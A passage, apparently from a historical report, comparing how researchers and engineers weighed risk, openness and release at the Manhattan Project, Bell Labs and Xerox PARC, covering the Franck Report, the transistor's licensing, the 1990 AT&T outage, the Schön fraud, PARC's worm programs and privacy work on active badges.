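The poll does not clearly show that the scientists opposed the bombing. Although 85 percent rejected the first option, 87 percent chose one of the first three, all of which allowed full use in the end. The most popular option did not specify what a "military demonstration" would hit. About two thirds of the academic staff in the groups Daniels covered took part. He did not separate researchers from engineers, and there seems to have been no comparable poll of DuPont's staff.

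By then, four more prominent physicists had advised the government to use the bomb. They were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. On 16 June 1945, they wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed, and said that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

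The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June, as *The Franck Report and Its Critics* recounts. It had already agreed on 1 June, before Franck's group finished writing, that the bomb should be used against Japan as soon as possible. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, suspects that Compton meant his covering note to weaken the Franck Report's effect.

### Profession or spare time

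One interpretation of this history is that engineers guard against failure and researchers against misuse. DuPont's engineers argued about fuel handling, siting and spare capacity, and apparently produced nothing like the Franck Report. Graves thought the bomb had probably ended the war and saved many American lives, including his future son-in-law's.

Several people do not fit the division between engineers and physicists. Wheeler was a physicist who spent much of the war listing ways the reactors could fail, and he believed that every month cut from the war saved at least half a million lives. Weinberg signed a petition for a demonstration of the bomb but said the bombing had never troubled him. Babcock, who spent his whole career at DuPont, told friends after the bombings that he would have dropped the bomb on a mountain outside Tokyo, where everyone in the city could see it.

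The other reading is that people protest when they have time to think. Byers points out that the Met Lab had largely solved its main problems before the war ended, so its staff began to discuss what would come afterwards. At Los Alamos, scientists were racing to assemble the bombs, and even when Germany was close to defeat, few asked whether to continue. Richard Feynman, a physicist there, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. The comparison is useful because both places had physicists. Hanford's engineers were busy too. Days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Worthington was warning that the reactors' graphite had lost 30 percent of its ability to conduct heat.

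Spare time can't be the full explanation, though. The technical group at DuPont's Wilmington headquarters disbanded around the start of 1945, and its members do not seem to have protested either. Chicago had Szilard, who had been trying to reach the President since March, and younger scientists who held seminars despite an army order to meet only in twos and threes. Compton had also told senior staff about the Interim Committee, so they knew where to send their objections. Many of DuPont's engineers may not have known, because of secrecy, that there was a decision to object to.

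The stage of the work seems to explain more than profession does about who protested, since it accounts for the difference between physicists in Chicago and at Los Alamos. Profession better explains the design disputes, although DuPont's fear of being blamed may explain them equally well.

The timing also affected how much a protest could achieve. In early 1943 the project still depended on the Met Lab's physicists, and General Groves, who ran it, came with Greenewalt to calm them. By June 1945 Hanford was producing plutonium and Los Alamos was assembling the bombs, so resignations in Chicago would probably not have delayed the bombs.

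## Bell Labs: open research inside a cautious telephone monopoly

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) employed both researchers and engineers for decades, whereas those who planned Hanford had different employers and worked together for only a few years. Bell Labs was the research and development arm of the Bell System, the group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) that ran most US telephone service. It opened in 1925 and belonged to a regulated monopoly until 1 January 1984, when an antitrust case broke up the Bell System.

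Bell Labs became famous for scientists who published and for telephone equipment that rarely failed. The telephone monopoly encouraged both openness and caution, so the first can't be credited solely to the lab's researchers, or the second solely to its engineers.

### A small research staff

Noll, who worked at Bell Labs as an engineer and researcher in the 1960s, gives staff totals for 1965 and 1981 in *Memories* (2015). Noll puts the formal Research Area at about 6 percent of employees for most of the organisation's history, and the first two research figures in the table apply that share to the staff totals. MIT Technology Review reported about 1,300 people in research in the late 1990s, when Bell Labs belonged to a new company, Lucent Technologies.

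| Date | All staff | In research | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | over 14,000 | about 840 | about 13,000 |
| 1981 | over 24,000 | about 1,440 | about 22,600 |
| Late 1990s | about 24,000 | about 1,300 | about 22,700 |

The last column includes machinists and clerks as well as development engineers. Alfred MacRae, a former Bell Labs director, puts the research share at 10 percent in the foreword to *Memories*. Research took about 12 percent of the budget, partly because some development departments did their own research. By any of these figures, Bell Labs was mainly an engineering organisation.

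Education did not separate the two groups. According to Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit*, over 2,000 of the almost 16,000 employees in 1976 had doctorates. The Research Area's six percent share of employees would be about 960 people, so at least half of those with doctorates probably worked outside it. Scientists and engineers also shared a title, Member of Technical Staff, which even the president used.

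Researchers had authority far out of proportion to their numbers. From 1951 until the late 1970s, the presidents of Bell Labs were Mervin Kelly, James Fisk and William Baker, two physicists and a chemist who had all worked as researchers. While Baker was head of research, he helped persuade Bell Labs to drop a long-running plan to send calls through hollow metal tubes and work on optical fibre instead. We therefore can't learn from Bell Labs what happens when engineers both outnumber researchers and run the organisation.

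### Publishing, and choosing what to study

The Bell System started a scientific periodical, the *Bell System Technical Journal*, in 1922, and it soon had a strong reputation among physicists, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Researchers also spoke at major conferences, and some taught at universities after they left. Publishing also helped researchers' pay, because department heads ranked their staff every year and, as Noll recalls, counted papers and talks along with patents and internal memoranda.

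Managers had a practical reason to allow this, because well-known research helped attract recruits, as the reputation route predicts. William Shockley, who later led the group that invented the transistor, found Bell Labs attractive as a student because he knew the work of Clinton Davisson, a physicist there who had shown that electrons can behave as waves. Davisson's 1937 Nobel Prize for that work made Bell Labs more attractive still.

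But authors had to clear papers internally before sending them out. Patent lawyers cared about the timing, because an inventor who publishes too early can lose the right to a patent. Baker oversaw the patent and legal departments as well as research, so he was responsible for both publishing discoveries and protecting them.

Most of the early staff published little or nothing. INCOIS's *Publications from the Bell Telephone Laboratories*, which draws on the science writer J. G. Crowther, reports that about 500 scientists contributed to about 1,100 papers between 1920 and 1937. By 1937, Bell Labs employed about 2,000 scientists.

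Researchers who were free to publish also could not always choose their subjects. Davisson had to persuade managers to let him study electron waves, because his assigned work came out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. In 1932 Karl Jansky, who was looking for sources of static on transatlantic radio calls, found that some of it came from space. His discovery began radio astronomy, but managers barred him from pursuing it because it had too little to do with telephones.

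In 1938, Kelly loosened the rules for a small group that included Shockley, letting them choose their own problems within semiconductor physics. Later researchers often remembered having complete freedom. *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?* (Corneliussen, 2013) quotes the physicist Douglas Osheroff as saying that he and his colleagues could research whatever they wanted. Such claims upset Baker, who told Noll that managers did choose the areas of research, in a way that left researchers believing they had much freedom.

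Both men may be right. A physicist who was hired to study solids and wanted to study them might never reach the limit. Noll reached it in the 1970s, when he calculated that households' telephone bills were subsidising businesses. The government was then suing to break up the Bell System. He writes that managers punished him by telling him to leave Bell Labs, and he moved to AT&T.

### The release of the transistor

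A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, which previously required a bulky vacuum tube that often burned out. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two physicists in Shockley's group, had one working in December 1947. Bell Labs kept it secret for about six months while lawyers prepared the patents. Brinkman (2003), who was head of research at Bell Labs until 2001, writes in *Integrity in Industrial Research* that the inventors worried during those months that physicists at Purdue University, who had studied one of the same materials, would announce a transistor first.

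In late June 1948, Bell Labs showed the transistor to the armed services, which could have asked to keep it secret but did not. Bell Labs announced it publicly about a week later.

After announcing the transistor, Bell taught other companies how to make it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes a meeting in September 1951 for military engineers and their suppliers, and a nine-day symposium in April 1952 for over 100 people from almost 40 companies. The symposium covered how transistors worked and how to manufacture them, including practical knowledge that no patent would have contained. Over 30 companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

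### Scientific norms or antitrust pressure

The government had sued in January 1949 to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. Commentators at the time thought Bell was sharing the transistor to placate the authorities. Nagler and colleagues also report a technical motive. Jack Morton, a Bell Labs engineer, favoured licensing because he expected to learn from other companies' improvements, and internal memos from a decade later describe the same hope.

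The lawsuit can't have caused the scientific publishing, because the journal began 27 years before it and the transistor was announced six months before it. Bell had faced federal investigations earlier, though, so a general wariness of regulators may still have played a part. The lawsuit is a better explanation for the 1952 symposium, where Bell taught manufacturing techniques to other companies while the case was pending. Brinkman points out that patents let a company reveal its research without losing its rights, but that companies don't normally reveal the detailed designs and processes behind a product. Scientists' belief in sharing results doesn't explain the symposium very well, because the techniques taught there were industrial know-how.

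In 1956 Bell settled the case by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes its two main terms. Bell had to license all its existing patents without charge, and it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. There were 7,820 of these patents, 1.3 percent of all those then in force in the United States.

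To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's and compared this with citations of similar patents that Bell did not own. Citations of the Bell patents rose by 17 percent over five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6 percent among large, old companies. Citations did not rise in telecommunications equipment, where open patents did little for competitors because the main customers were still Bell's operating companies, which bought from Western Electric.

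After 1956, the law required some of Bell's generosity, and the ban on entering other industries meant that it lost little by sharing some of its other work. A discovery useful for computers, for example, was worth less to a company that could not sell computers. At a seminar three months after the break-up, the physicist Arno Penzias, then head of research, said that AT&T used to give some information away because it could not enter new areas, according to the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's notes of the meeting, *Research at Bell* (1984). Now that it could, he said, it would sell or trade the information instead. He expected more discoveries to appear as patents before anyone published them, and published reports to become much less technical.

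The break-up changed Bell's incentives much faster than it changed its staff. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found that it caused no major change in staffing or funding, but thought competition might make Bell Labs more secretive. Penzias would have had little reason to expect the lab's openness to change if it had depended only on the researchers' values.

His forecast was only partly right, at least for scientific papers. MIT Technology Review cites a study in which Bell Labs led the world in citations of influential physical science papers from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 to IBM's 13,020. Its researchers were still publishing important work more than a decade after the monopoly ended. But citation counts don't measure what researchers left out of their papers or what the company had stopped teaching outsiders.

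### Control charts and the two-hour target

The engineers were cautious because, as Bell Labs says of its earliest work in its company history, "the system had to work". Kelly first made his name there by improving reliability. According to a National Academies memoir, his group extended the life of the vacuum tubes used to amplify long-distance calls from 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous use) to 80,000 hours (about nine years).

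Walter Shewhart worked on the variation between manufactured parts. American Heritage's *Bell Labs* credits him with coining the term "quality control" and developing statistical methods for monitoring factories. The best known is the control chart, which inspectors use to judge when a day's results are bad enough to investigate.

Suppose a factory tests 100 relays a day, and over many days an average of 10 fail. Even if nothing changes in the factory, the number will vary by chance. If each relay independently has a 10 percent probability of failing, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical daily variation, is

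√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

Shewhart put limits three standard deviations above and below the average, here 1 and 19. An inspector who finds 22 failures looks for a cause, such as a worn tool, because chance alone would produce more than 19 on only about one day in 500. If there are 16, the inspector leaves the machine alone, because adjusting it in response to chance usually makes its output more variable.

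The chart makes it harder for a manager in a hurry to explain away a bad result, because the inspector set the limits in advance. It doesn't establish whether 10 failures a day is acceptable. Shewhart, who devised this classic engineering safeguard for a factory problem, was trained as a researcher and had a doctorate in physics.

Electronic switching required a reliability target for a whole system. A telephone exchange connects one line to another, and until the 1960s exchanges did this with moving parts. The engineers who developed Bell's first large electronic exchange, which opened in 1965, reportedly aimed for no more than two hours out of service in 40 years, or three minutes a year.

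They relied on duplication. If a processor is out of action for one hour in every 1,000, and a second processor fails independently of it, both will be out together for a fraction of the time equal to

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one hour in a million, or about 20 minutes in 40 years, which is well within the target. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

Development engineers set standards like this one, and they had to satisfy the operating companies, whose customers already expected a telephone to work whenever they picked it up. Researchers seem to have had little say in these standards. Western Electric paid for specific development work while AT&T paid for research, so the two groups also answered to different parts of the Bell System. But Bell Labs sent some technical staff to work at a telephone company for a few months to see how people there used the equipment.

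Some of Bell's caution was self-interested. Its operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, and Bell argued that other companies' equipment could harm the network. Some of its engineers no doubt believed this, but the rule also protected Western Electric's sales. In 1975, under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator, Bell Labs introduced a plug that let customers connect telephones easily. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is refusing to release or connect something for safety or for profit.

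### The network failure of January 1990

For nine hours on 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance calls that people tried to make through AT&T failed. The fault was in software for the No. 4 ESS, a large electronic switch that Bell Labs had put into service in 1976 after $150 million of development. The previous month, AT&T had updated the software in all 114 of its No. 4 ESS switches to speed up the messages between them.

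The failure began when a switch in New York detected a minor fault and reset itself, which took a few seconds. It signalled the other switches to stop sending it calls, then resumed sending calls to them once it was working again. Each neighbouring switch then changed its records to show that New York was back. If a second message arrived during this change, within about a hundredth of a second, a programming error caused the switch to overwrite some of its own data. The switch's safeguards detected the damage and reset it. When it came back, its messages triggered the same error in its neighbours, and the resets spread across the country and kept repeating. Engineers eventually stopped them by reducing the message traffic, and then removed the software update.

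Each switch had a backup processor, but the backup ran the same software and failed in the same way. Resetting a switch, which was the right response to a single damaged machine, made things worse because every reset damaged other switches. DuPont's extra fuel channels at Hanford helped against a danger that nobody had predicted in detail, but AT&T's extra processors did not help against an error they all shared. Running older software on some of the switches might have contained the failure, but AT&T would have had to maintain two versions.

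The 1990 outage lasted nine hours, four and a half times the two hours of downtime that the target allowed over 40 years. The comparison is a little unfair because the target applied to a single exchange, and each switch in 1990 was out for only seconds at a time. But it shows a weakness in the target, since every switch could come close to meeting it while the network as a whole was unusable.

The move towards software began under the monopoly, so competition may not fully explain the failure, even though AT&T had rivals by 1990 and the update was meant to make the network faster. *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, a report from 1983, says that nearly half of all Bell Labs employees worked on software, compared with 15 percent nine years earlier, and that the Bell System depended on about 35 million lines of code. The important change in the workforce may have been from hardware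 engineers to software engineers, which a count of researchers and engineers would miss. A single failure can't show that this change made the network less safe, particularly as software also let engineers fix faults without replacing equipment.

### Voiceprints and the Schön fraud

There is less evidence about how Bell's researchers looked for harm in their own work, but Noll describes one episode. Larry Kersta, a Bell Labs researcher, built a business on using "voiceprints", pictures of the sound frequencies in a person's speech, to identify suspects in criminal cases. Voices are not unique in the way fingerprints are, so the method could help convict innocent people. Some of his colleagues testified against it in court.

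These researchers understood the method's limits and were concerned about how it would be used, a concern like that in the Franck Report. But they spoke up after Kersta had started selling the method, which embarrassed Bell Labs, so they may have been acting partly to protect the organisation's reputation.

The fraud of Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, put nobody in physical danger, but it tested whether his colleagues would doubt results they were pleased to have. Between 1998 and 2001, he produced a paper about every eight days, reporting breakthroughs in superconductivity and in transistors made from unusual materials. Then physicists elsewhere noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments looked the same.

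In May 2002, Bell Labs appointed a committee of five, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. One member worked at Bell Labs and another at a company that Lucent had spun off. The committee received complaints about 25 papers with 20 co-authors and selected 24 allegations to examine. Its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct in 16. Six more were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication.

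Schön had used the same data to represent different materials and replaced measurements with curves calculated from equations. He admitted to much of this but said he had only wanted to present real effects more convincingly. The committee could not check whether the effects were real. Schön had deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and no working devices survived.

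Schön had also made almost all the devices and measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. In the 1960s, according to Noll, Bell Labs expected researchers to do their own laboratory work so that they would notice anything unexpected. This helps researchers avoid honest mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest one work unobserved. The old Bell Labs also required a colleague to read and sign any notebook entry that might lead to a patent, which would have helped. Schön did not keep systematic records, so there was little to sign.

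Cherry Murray, who directed research in physical science, said that managers had heard of problems with Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 (*Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*, Physics Today). They put the problems down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Brinkman denies that commercial pressure caused the fraud, since Schön did nearly all the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, and nobody planned to turn it into products. But he concedes that most managers were paying more attention to applied research, and that critics could accuse them of neglect.

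If that is right, Lucent's turn towards products reduced the supervision of research without putting pressure on the researchers themselves. A change in priorities could plausibly weaken a lab's checks in this way, though Brinkman had been in charge and so had an interest in how people explained the episode. Beasley and colleagues cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. They also found that the co-authors had largely met their responsibilities as scientists, but left questions open about one of them and noted that no clear standards existed.

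Publication helped expose the fraud because outsiders could compare the graphs, but it had also rewarded Schön for producing them. A development engineer who faked measurements for a telephone switch would probably have been caught sooner, when the switch failed, but nobody at Lucent was waiting to use Schön's transistors.

### Monopoly, regulation and long planning

Bell's monopoly affected both its openness and its caution, and it lasted for almost the whole period in which Bell Labs built its reputation. Telephone customers paid for the research. Penzias said the money had been part of the 2.5 percent of every telephone bill that went to AT&T for central services. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes this income as more than enough to fund wide-ranging research for almost six decades. Researchers can publish more freely when their budget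 does not depend on the next product, and a company with few rivals has little to lose if they read its papers.

Regulation also made reliability cheaper for Bell. Regulators let the company earn a set rate of return on the money it invested. If the permitted rate were 8 percent, spending an extra $1 million on duplicate equipment would let Bell earn another $80,000 a year, as long as the regulator accepted the expense. An unregulated company would have to hope customers would pay more for a network that rarely failed. The Bell System also owned the exchanges, the lines and usually the telephones, so it paid for repairs when its engineers cut corners.

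The telephone monopoly could also plan over decades. A 40-year target makes much more sense for a company that expects to be running the same exchange in 40 years than for one that may have lost its customers by then. Long planning can't be necessary for caution, because DuPont's engineers were just as careful at Hanford with a plant they built in a hurry for a war. But it removes one of the usual arguments against caution, that a delay will let someone else get there first.

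The monopoly probably influenced who worked at Bell Labs. Noll thought its protection from competition attracted people who avoided personal risk, and most of them stayed for their whole careers. Some of those who wanted to build companies left. Shockley went to California to start a semiconductor firm, and Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments, which soon sold transistors for pocket radios. If Noll is right, the engineers' caution came partly from the kind of employer they had chosen, and a competitive company that hired the same number of engineers might not get the same caution from them.

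## Xerox PARC: a research lab kept apart from its product engineers

Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, kept its researchers apart from its development engineers, whereas Bell Labs put both in one organisation. In 1970 Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, far from the executives in the eastern United States who decided what the company sold. PARC's researchers had unusual freedom to choose their work, and they built a personal computer and a laser printer years before customers could buy either. They had much less say over products, so it is easier at PARC than at Bell Labs to separate the risks researchers notice from those they can act on.

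### The laboratories and the Star's developers

PARC began with perhaps fewer than 20 people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), which draws on interviews with staff and former staff. By 1985 it employed about 350, including managers and support staff. The Computer Science Laboratory and the Systems Science Laboratory did most of the work on computers. A General Science Laboratory studied materials, and an Optical Science Laboratory developed the laser printer. Researchers formed their own groups, and a project went ahead if the person proposing it could persuade enough colleagues to join.

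Many of these researchers spent their days building machines. Alan Kay, who led a group designing software that children could use, recalled that the founders swore to engineer every system they made for 100 users. Some of their colleagues thought that building things was not research. The best-known result was the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could show pictures as well as text. The first one ran in April 1973, and about 200 were in daily use by the end of 1976. Xerox eventually built more than 1,200, according to *Of mice and menus*. PARC's staff differed from product engineers more in their users, who were mostly colleagues, than in their daily work.

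In 1975 Xerox formed a separate Systems Development Department to turn PARC's research into office products. *A retrospective on the development of Star* (1982), an account from inside the department, describes its main project, the Star, an office computer that went on sale in 1981. The Star's development group grew to 20 people within six months and to 45 over the following three years. In 1981 about 25 of the programmers were in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and ten were in Palo Alto.

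The two organisations shared a good deal of technology. The Star's programmers worked on Altos, wrote in a programming language from PARC, and sent files over Ethernet, the office network that PARC had invented. They were not especially conservative either. The department was chartered to innovate, its staff hoped to build "the ultimate professional workstation", and they designed the software for text, graphics and page layout three times.

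### Who published, who shipped and who decided

PARC's researchers published relatively few articles in their first five years, although the building was very open. At a staff meeting in 1971, a man who worked at Stanford University and had come along with friends suggested a way to report PARC's results to the rest of Xerox. Jack Goldman, the company's head of research, praised the suggestion.

PARC became less open after *Rolling Stone* ran an article in the early 1970s that counted the lab's staff among the "computer bums". David Thornburg, a researcher there, told IEEE Spectrum that management threatened to shut the lab if anything similar happened again, and that the lab introduced badges at about that time. Another researcher, Alvy Ray Smith, thought Xerox was afraid of looking unreliable to investors. The company tightened its publication norms to protect its image, and nobody seems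 to have argued that the research was dangerous.

Researchers could take risks in publishing, too. Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology developed a simpler way to design computer chips. In the summer of 1977, while the method was still untested, they used PARC's own equipment to print it as a textbook that looked finished. Conway said that a reader who didn't look twice might take it for "a completely sound, proven thing". The method worked, and more than 100 universities later taught it.

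Executives elsewhere, including those on a Product Review Committee in Rochester, New York, made the decisions about products. The table lists four cases that people from PARC and its supporters at Xerox described to IEEE Spectrum.

| Date | What PARC's side wanted | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | To bid to supply five laser printers to a government laboratory | An executive refused | Repairs might have cost Xerox $150,000 over the contract |
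| 1974 | To sell a laser printer based on an existing copier | Xerox chose the laser design but released it only in 1977 | Xerox insisted on using a newer copier |
| August 1976 | To mass-produce a new version of the Alto | Xerox refused | None reported |
| About 1979 | To sell the Notetaker, a portable computer | Executives made promises but no decision | They were too spread out to hold the meeting |

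In every case, the people on PARC's side wanted to release something sooner, and the executives held them back. The accounts come mainly from PARC's side, so they may be unfair to the executives, but former researchers had little reason to make up their own wish to release sooner.

PARC had some freedom to distribute equipment that was not a product. From 1974 a group there bought used copiers, fitted them with lasers and supplied several dozen of the printers to other parts of Xerox and to universities. Researchers could also run almost anything they wanted on PARC's own network, where they had to manage the risks themselves.

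### The worm that crashed 100 computers

At night, most of the Altos at PARC sat idle, running a memory test. John Shoch and Jon Hupp wanted to use them as one large computer. In *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), they described software that could spread across the network from one idle machine to the next. They took the name from a science-fiction novel in which nobody can stop a program called a tapeworm.

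A worm consisted of several copies of a program, called segments, each on a different computer. To add a segment, an existing one asked another machine whether it was idle. If the answer was yes, the segment asked the machine to restart over the network and sent it a copy of the worm to run. Each segment then regularly sent its status to all the others. If one fell silent, the rest presumed it dead and gave one of their number the job of finding a replacement. With *n* segments, every round of updates took

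*n* × (*n* − 1) messages

which is 6 for a worm of three segments but 9,900 for a worm of 100, so Shoch and Hupp kept most worms small.

One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another telephoned people to wake them up. A more practical one tested the network connections between as many as 120 computers.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. When someone restarted a machine's memory test, the worm took over the machine and loaded a new segment of itself, which crashed. The worm was still incomplete, so it searched for another computer. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted as it moved between machines, but they never confirmed it. They couldn't tell which machines were still running worm segments, and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

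The researchers had prepared for something like this because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate control program could send a message telling every worm to stop, whatever else it was doing. They sent it and the worms stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The damage was limited because Shoch and Hupp had also taken precautions. People sometimes left their disks in idle machines, and a stray program could have destroyed their work, so the two left out the software that a worm would have needed to write to a disk. A crashed Alto was a nuisance, but the next user could restart it.

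After the failure, Shoch and Hupp wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. They also made segments exchange more information, and made a segment destroy itself if it kept having trouble receiving messages from the others. They had found that a loose cable could make a worm grow. If the two segments of a worm lost their connection, each would register the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving four segments when the connection returned. Shoch and Hupp admitted that they did not fully understand the unstable growth, but later worms ran without trouble, one for over a month.

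This is good evidence that researchers paid attention to risk. The stop message, like DuPont's spare fuel channels, is the kind of safeguard people usually associate with engineers. AT&T's engineers took hours to stop the spreading resets of 1990, but they were running a public telephone network, while Shoch and Hupp could tolerate losing every machine in the experiment until morning. Shoch and Hupp also left the worm unattended overnight before they had a program to watch it. They mention no approval from anyone else, and their colleagues had to trust their judgement.

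They also told outsiders quickly. Shoch and Hupp (1980) offered the full report to other network researchers in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* in May 1980, nearly two years before the journal article. The failure was embarrassing, but it was also one of their most interesting results, so publishing it probably helped their reputations. An engineer whose product had crashed 100 customers' computers would have had much less to gain from publishing. The journal article also explained how to build a worm, although anyone copying the method needed a network of machines that would restart on request.

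### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The second episode concerned nuclear war, a risk from outside the lab. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer designer at PARC, sent the staff a message about the danger and announced a discussion group on the internal network. Ornstein's *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2019) says statements by Alexander Haig, then US Secretary of State, prompted the message. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2016), Ornstein recalled that sending it took some courage, because colleagues never discussed politics at work. Some welcomed the message, while others replied that he shouldn't raise such things there.

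Researchers from Stanford and others nearby joined the discussion. The group held an organising meeting in June 1982, took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), and incorporated in March 1983, according to SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*. It later had branches in at least 30 countries and lasted until 2013, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025).

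CPSR's early arguments were mainly technical. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. CPSR's members argued that the system's software was likely to contain errors, and that a defence which had to respond almost instantly would depend on computers too complex to trust. They disagreed about whether to say that such work was also morally wrong. Ornstein hoped CPSR had helped to limit the project, but thought the project's cost and repeated test failures had done far more.

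One reason this started at PARC is the kind of people who worked there. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that computer scientists knew PARC as a place to work without pressure to seek military funding. Ornstein had left his previous employer, which helped build the network that preceded the internet, because its work was becoming more military. He had opposed the Vietnam War years earlier, so his worry about weapons did not begin at PARC.

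Another reason is that speaking up at PARC was fairly safe. Early members told Finn and DuPont that managers did not support the activism but did not threaten anyone over it. In the same period, workers in Silicon Valley's chip factories, many of them immigrant women, tried to unionise over toxic chemicals and unsafe conditions, and companies fired organisers. Engineers on defence contracts who joined another activist group risked losing their security clearances. This fits the idea that whether people protest depends on what they risk by it. It also helped that CPSR was criticising the government. PARC's managers might have been less tolerant of a campaign against a Xerox product.

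Having more free time probably mattered as well. Ornstein had spent about two years helping to lead the design of the Dorado, a faster successor to the Alto, and described the work as brutal. His part in it was winding down in early 1980, and that year he and a student, John Maxwell, designed a program for writing out music, with Maxwell writing the software. The Chicago scientists who protested over the atomic bomb had also finished their most urgent work by then. But Reagan's election and the tension with the Soviet Union explain the date of Ornstein's message at least as well, and one person's schedule is weak evidence about a whole lab.

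Ornstein is also hard to classify. He designed hardware for a living, which makes him an engineer by most definitions, but he did it in a research lab, for colleagues, with little commercial pressure. His case suggests that the protest had more to do with his workplace than with his training.

### Tracking people around the office

Around 1990 PARC's researchers faced a risk that their own inventions created. Mark Weiser, who led the Computer Science Laboratory, wanted computers to fade into the background, with many small ones in every room. To be useful, these machines had to detect who was nearby. Staff at PARC and at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, tried out "active badges", which sent infrared signals to sensors in the building so that a computer could locate each wearer. The badges came from Olivetti's laboratory, also in Cambridge.

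A system that forwards calls to the nearest telephone can also let a manager see how long someone spent at lunch. Weiser raised this problem in the 1991 *Scientific American* article that introduced ubiquitous computing to the public. He warned that computers sensing people in every room could serve a totalitarian government very well.

Two papers from 1993 proposed ways to protect people's privacy in these systems. At PARC, Mike Spreitzer and Marvin Theimer designed a system in which each person had a software agent that held their location information and decided who could see it, so there was no central database that anyone in charge could search. At EuroPARC, Victoria Bellotti and Abigail Sellen studied offices that used cameras and microphones as well as badges. They argued that people need feedback about what a system records and who receives it, and control over both.

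These researchers looked for harm while the systems were still prototypes and their design was easy to change. They also had a personal reason to care, because they and their colleagues wore the badges. Most of PARC's famous computer scientists had left by then, so the lab's attention to risk did not depend on one group of friends from the 1970s. But it may have depended on the kinds of researcher Xerox hired. Bellotti and Sellen specialised in how people use technology, and a lab with as many researchers but nobody in that field might have studied the sensors and overlooked the lunch breaks.

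None of this shows how Xerox would have treated privacy in a product. Adding a privacy control to a prototype takes some of a researcher's time, but adding one to a product may lose the company sales to employers who want to watch their staff.

### Slow release was not cautious release

These episodes and the history of the Alto do not show that a lab full of researchers releases its work cautiously. PARC had a working personal computer in 1973, and Xerox did not sell the Star until 1981. But a delay counts as deployment caution only if someone held the product back because it might do harm, and none of the reasons people gave for Xerox's delays was a concern about harm.

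Historians and former staff have offered other explanations. Until the mid-1970s no part of Xerox had the job of turning PARC's prototypes into products. Warren Teitelman, a PARC researcher, admitted to IEEE Spectrum that he and his colleagues had assumed someone would pick up their work. Kay said that Xerox had promised ten years of funding but never promised to sell the results. The rest of the company found PARC's staff strange, and some of those staff encouraged this by acting superior.

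Cost was also a problem. Ornstein points out that PARC had to use large, expensive components, expecting them to become small and cheap. According to *A retrospective on the development of Star*, the Alto was good for research but lacked the memory handling that a sophisticated product needed. Some of the eight years therefore went to ordinary engineering, including several major redesigns.

Xerox's main business, copiers, also drew the company away from computers. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Paul A. Strassmann*, formerly Xerox's chief computer executive, covers how the computer division got on with the established copier business and Xerox's later move away from computers. The laser printer, which was closest to a copier, did reach customers, and IEEE Spectrum reports that its profits more than repaid Xerox's first ten years of spending on PARC. Xerox failed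 to sell the products furthest from its existing business and did well with the nearest one, which looks more like commercial habit than caution.

These explanations are hard to rank, because they all applied at once and most of the witnesses had a stake in the answer. The ranking hardly matters for the question of safety, since all the explanations are commercial, technical or organisational. The Alto is also a poor test of deployment caution, because few people in 1976 thought an office computer could hurt anyone. PARC's researchers might have been less eager to see a drug or a weapon on sale.

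Several PARC researchers left in the early 1980s because they were tired of watching other companies sell machines like theirs. Larry Tesler, who had spent a year taking the Notetaker around the country to show executives, went to Apple. James Mitchell said that he and his colleagues built real things because they wanted a chance to affect the world. If these researchers had been able to decide when to release products, Xerox would probably have released its computers earlier.

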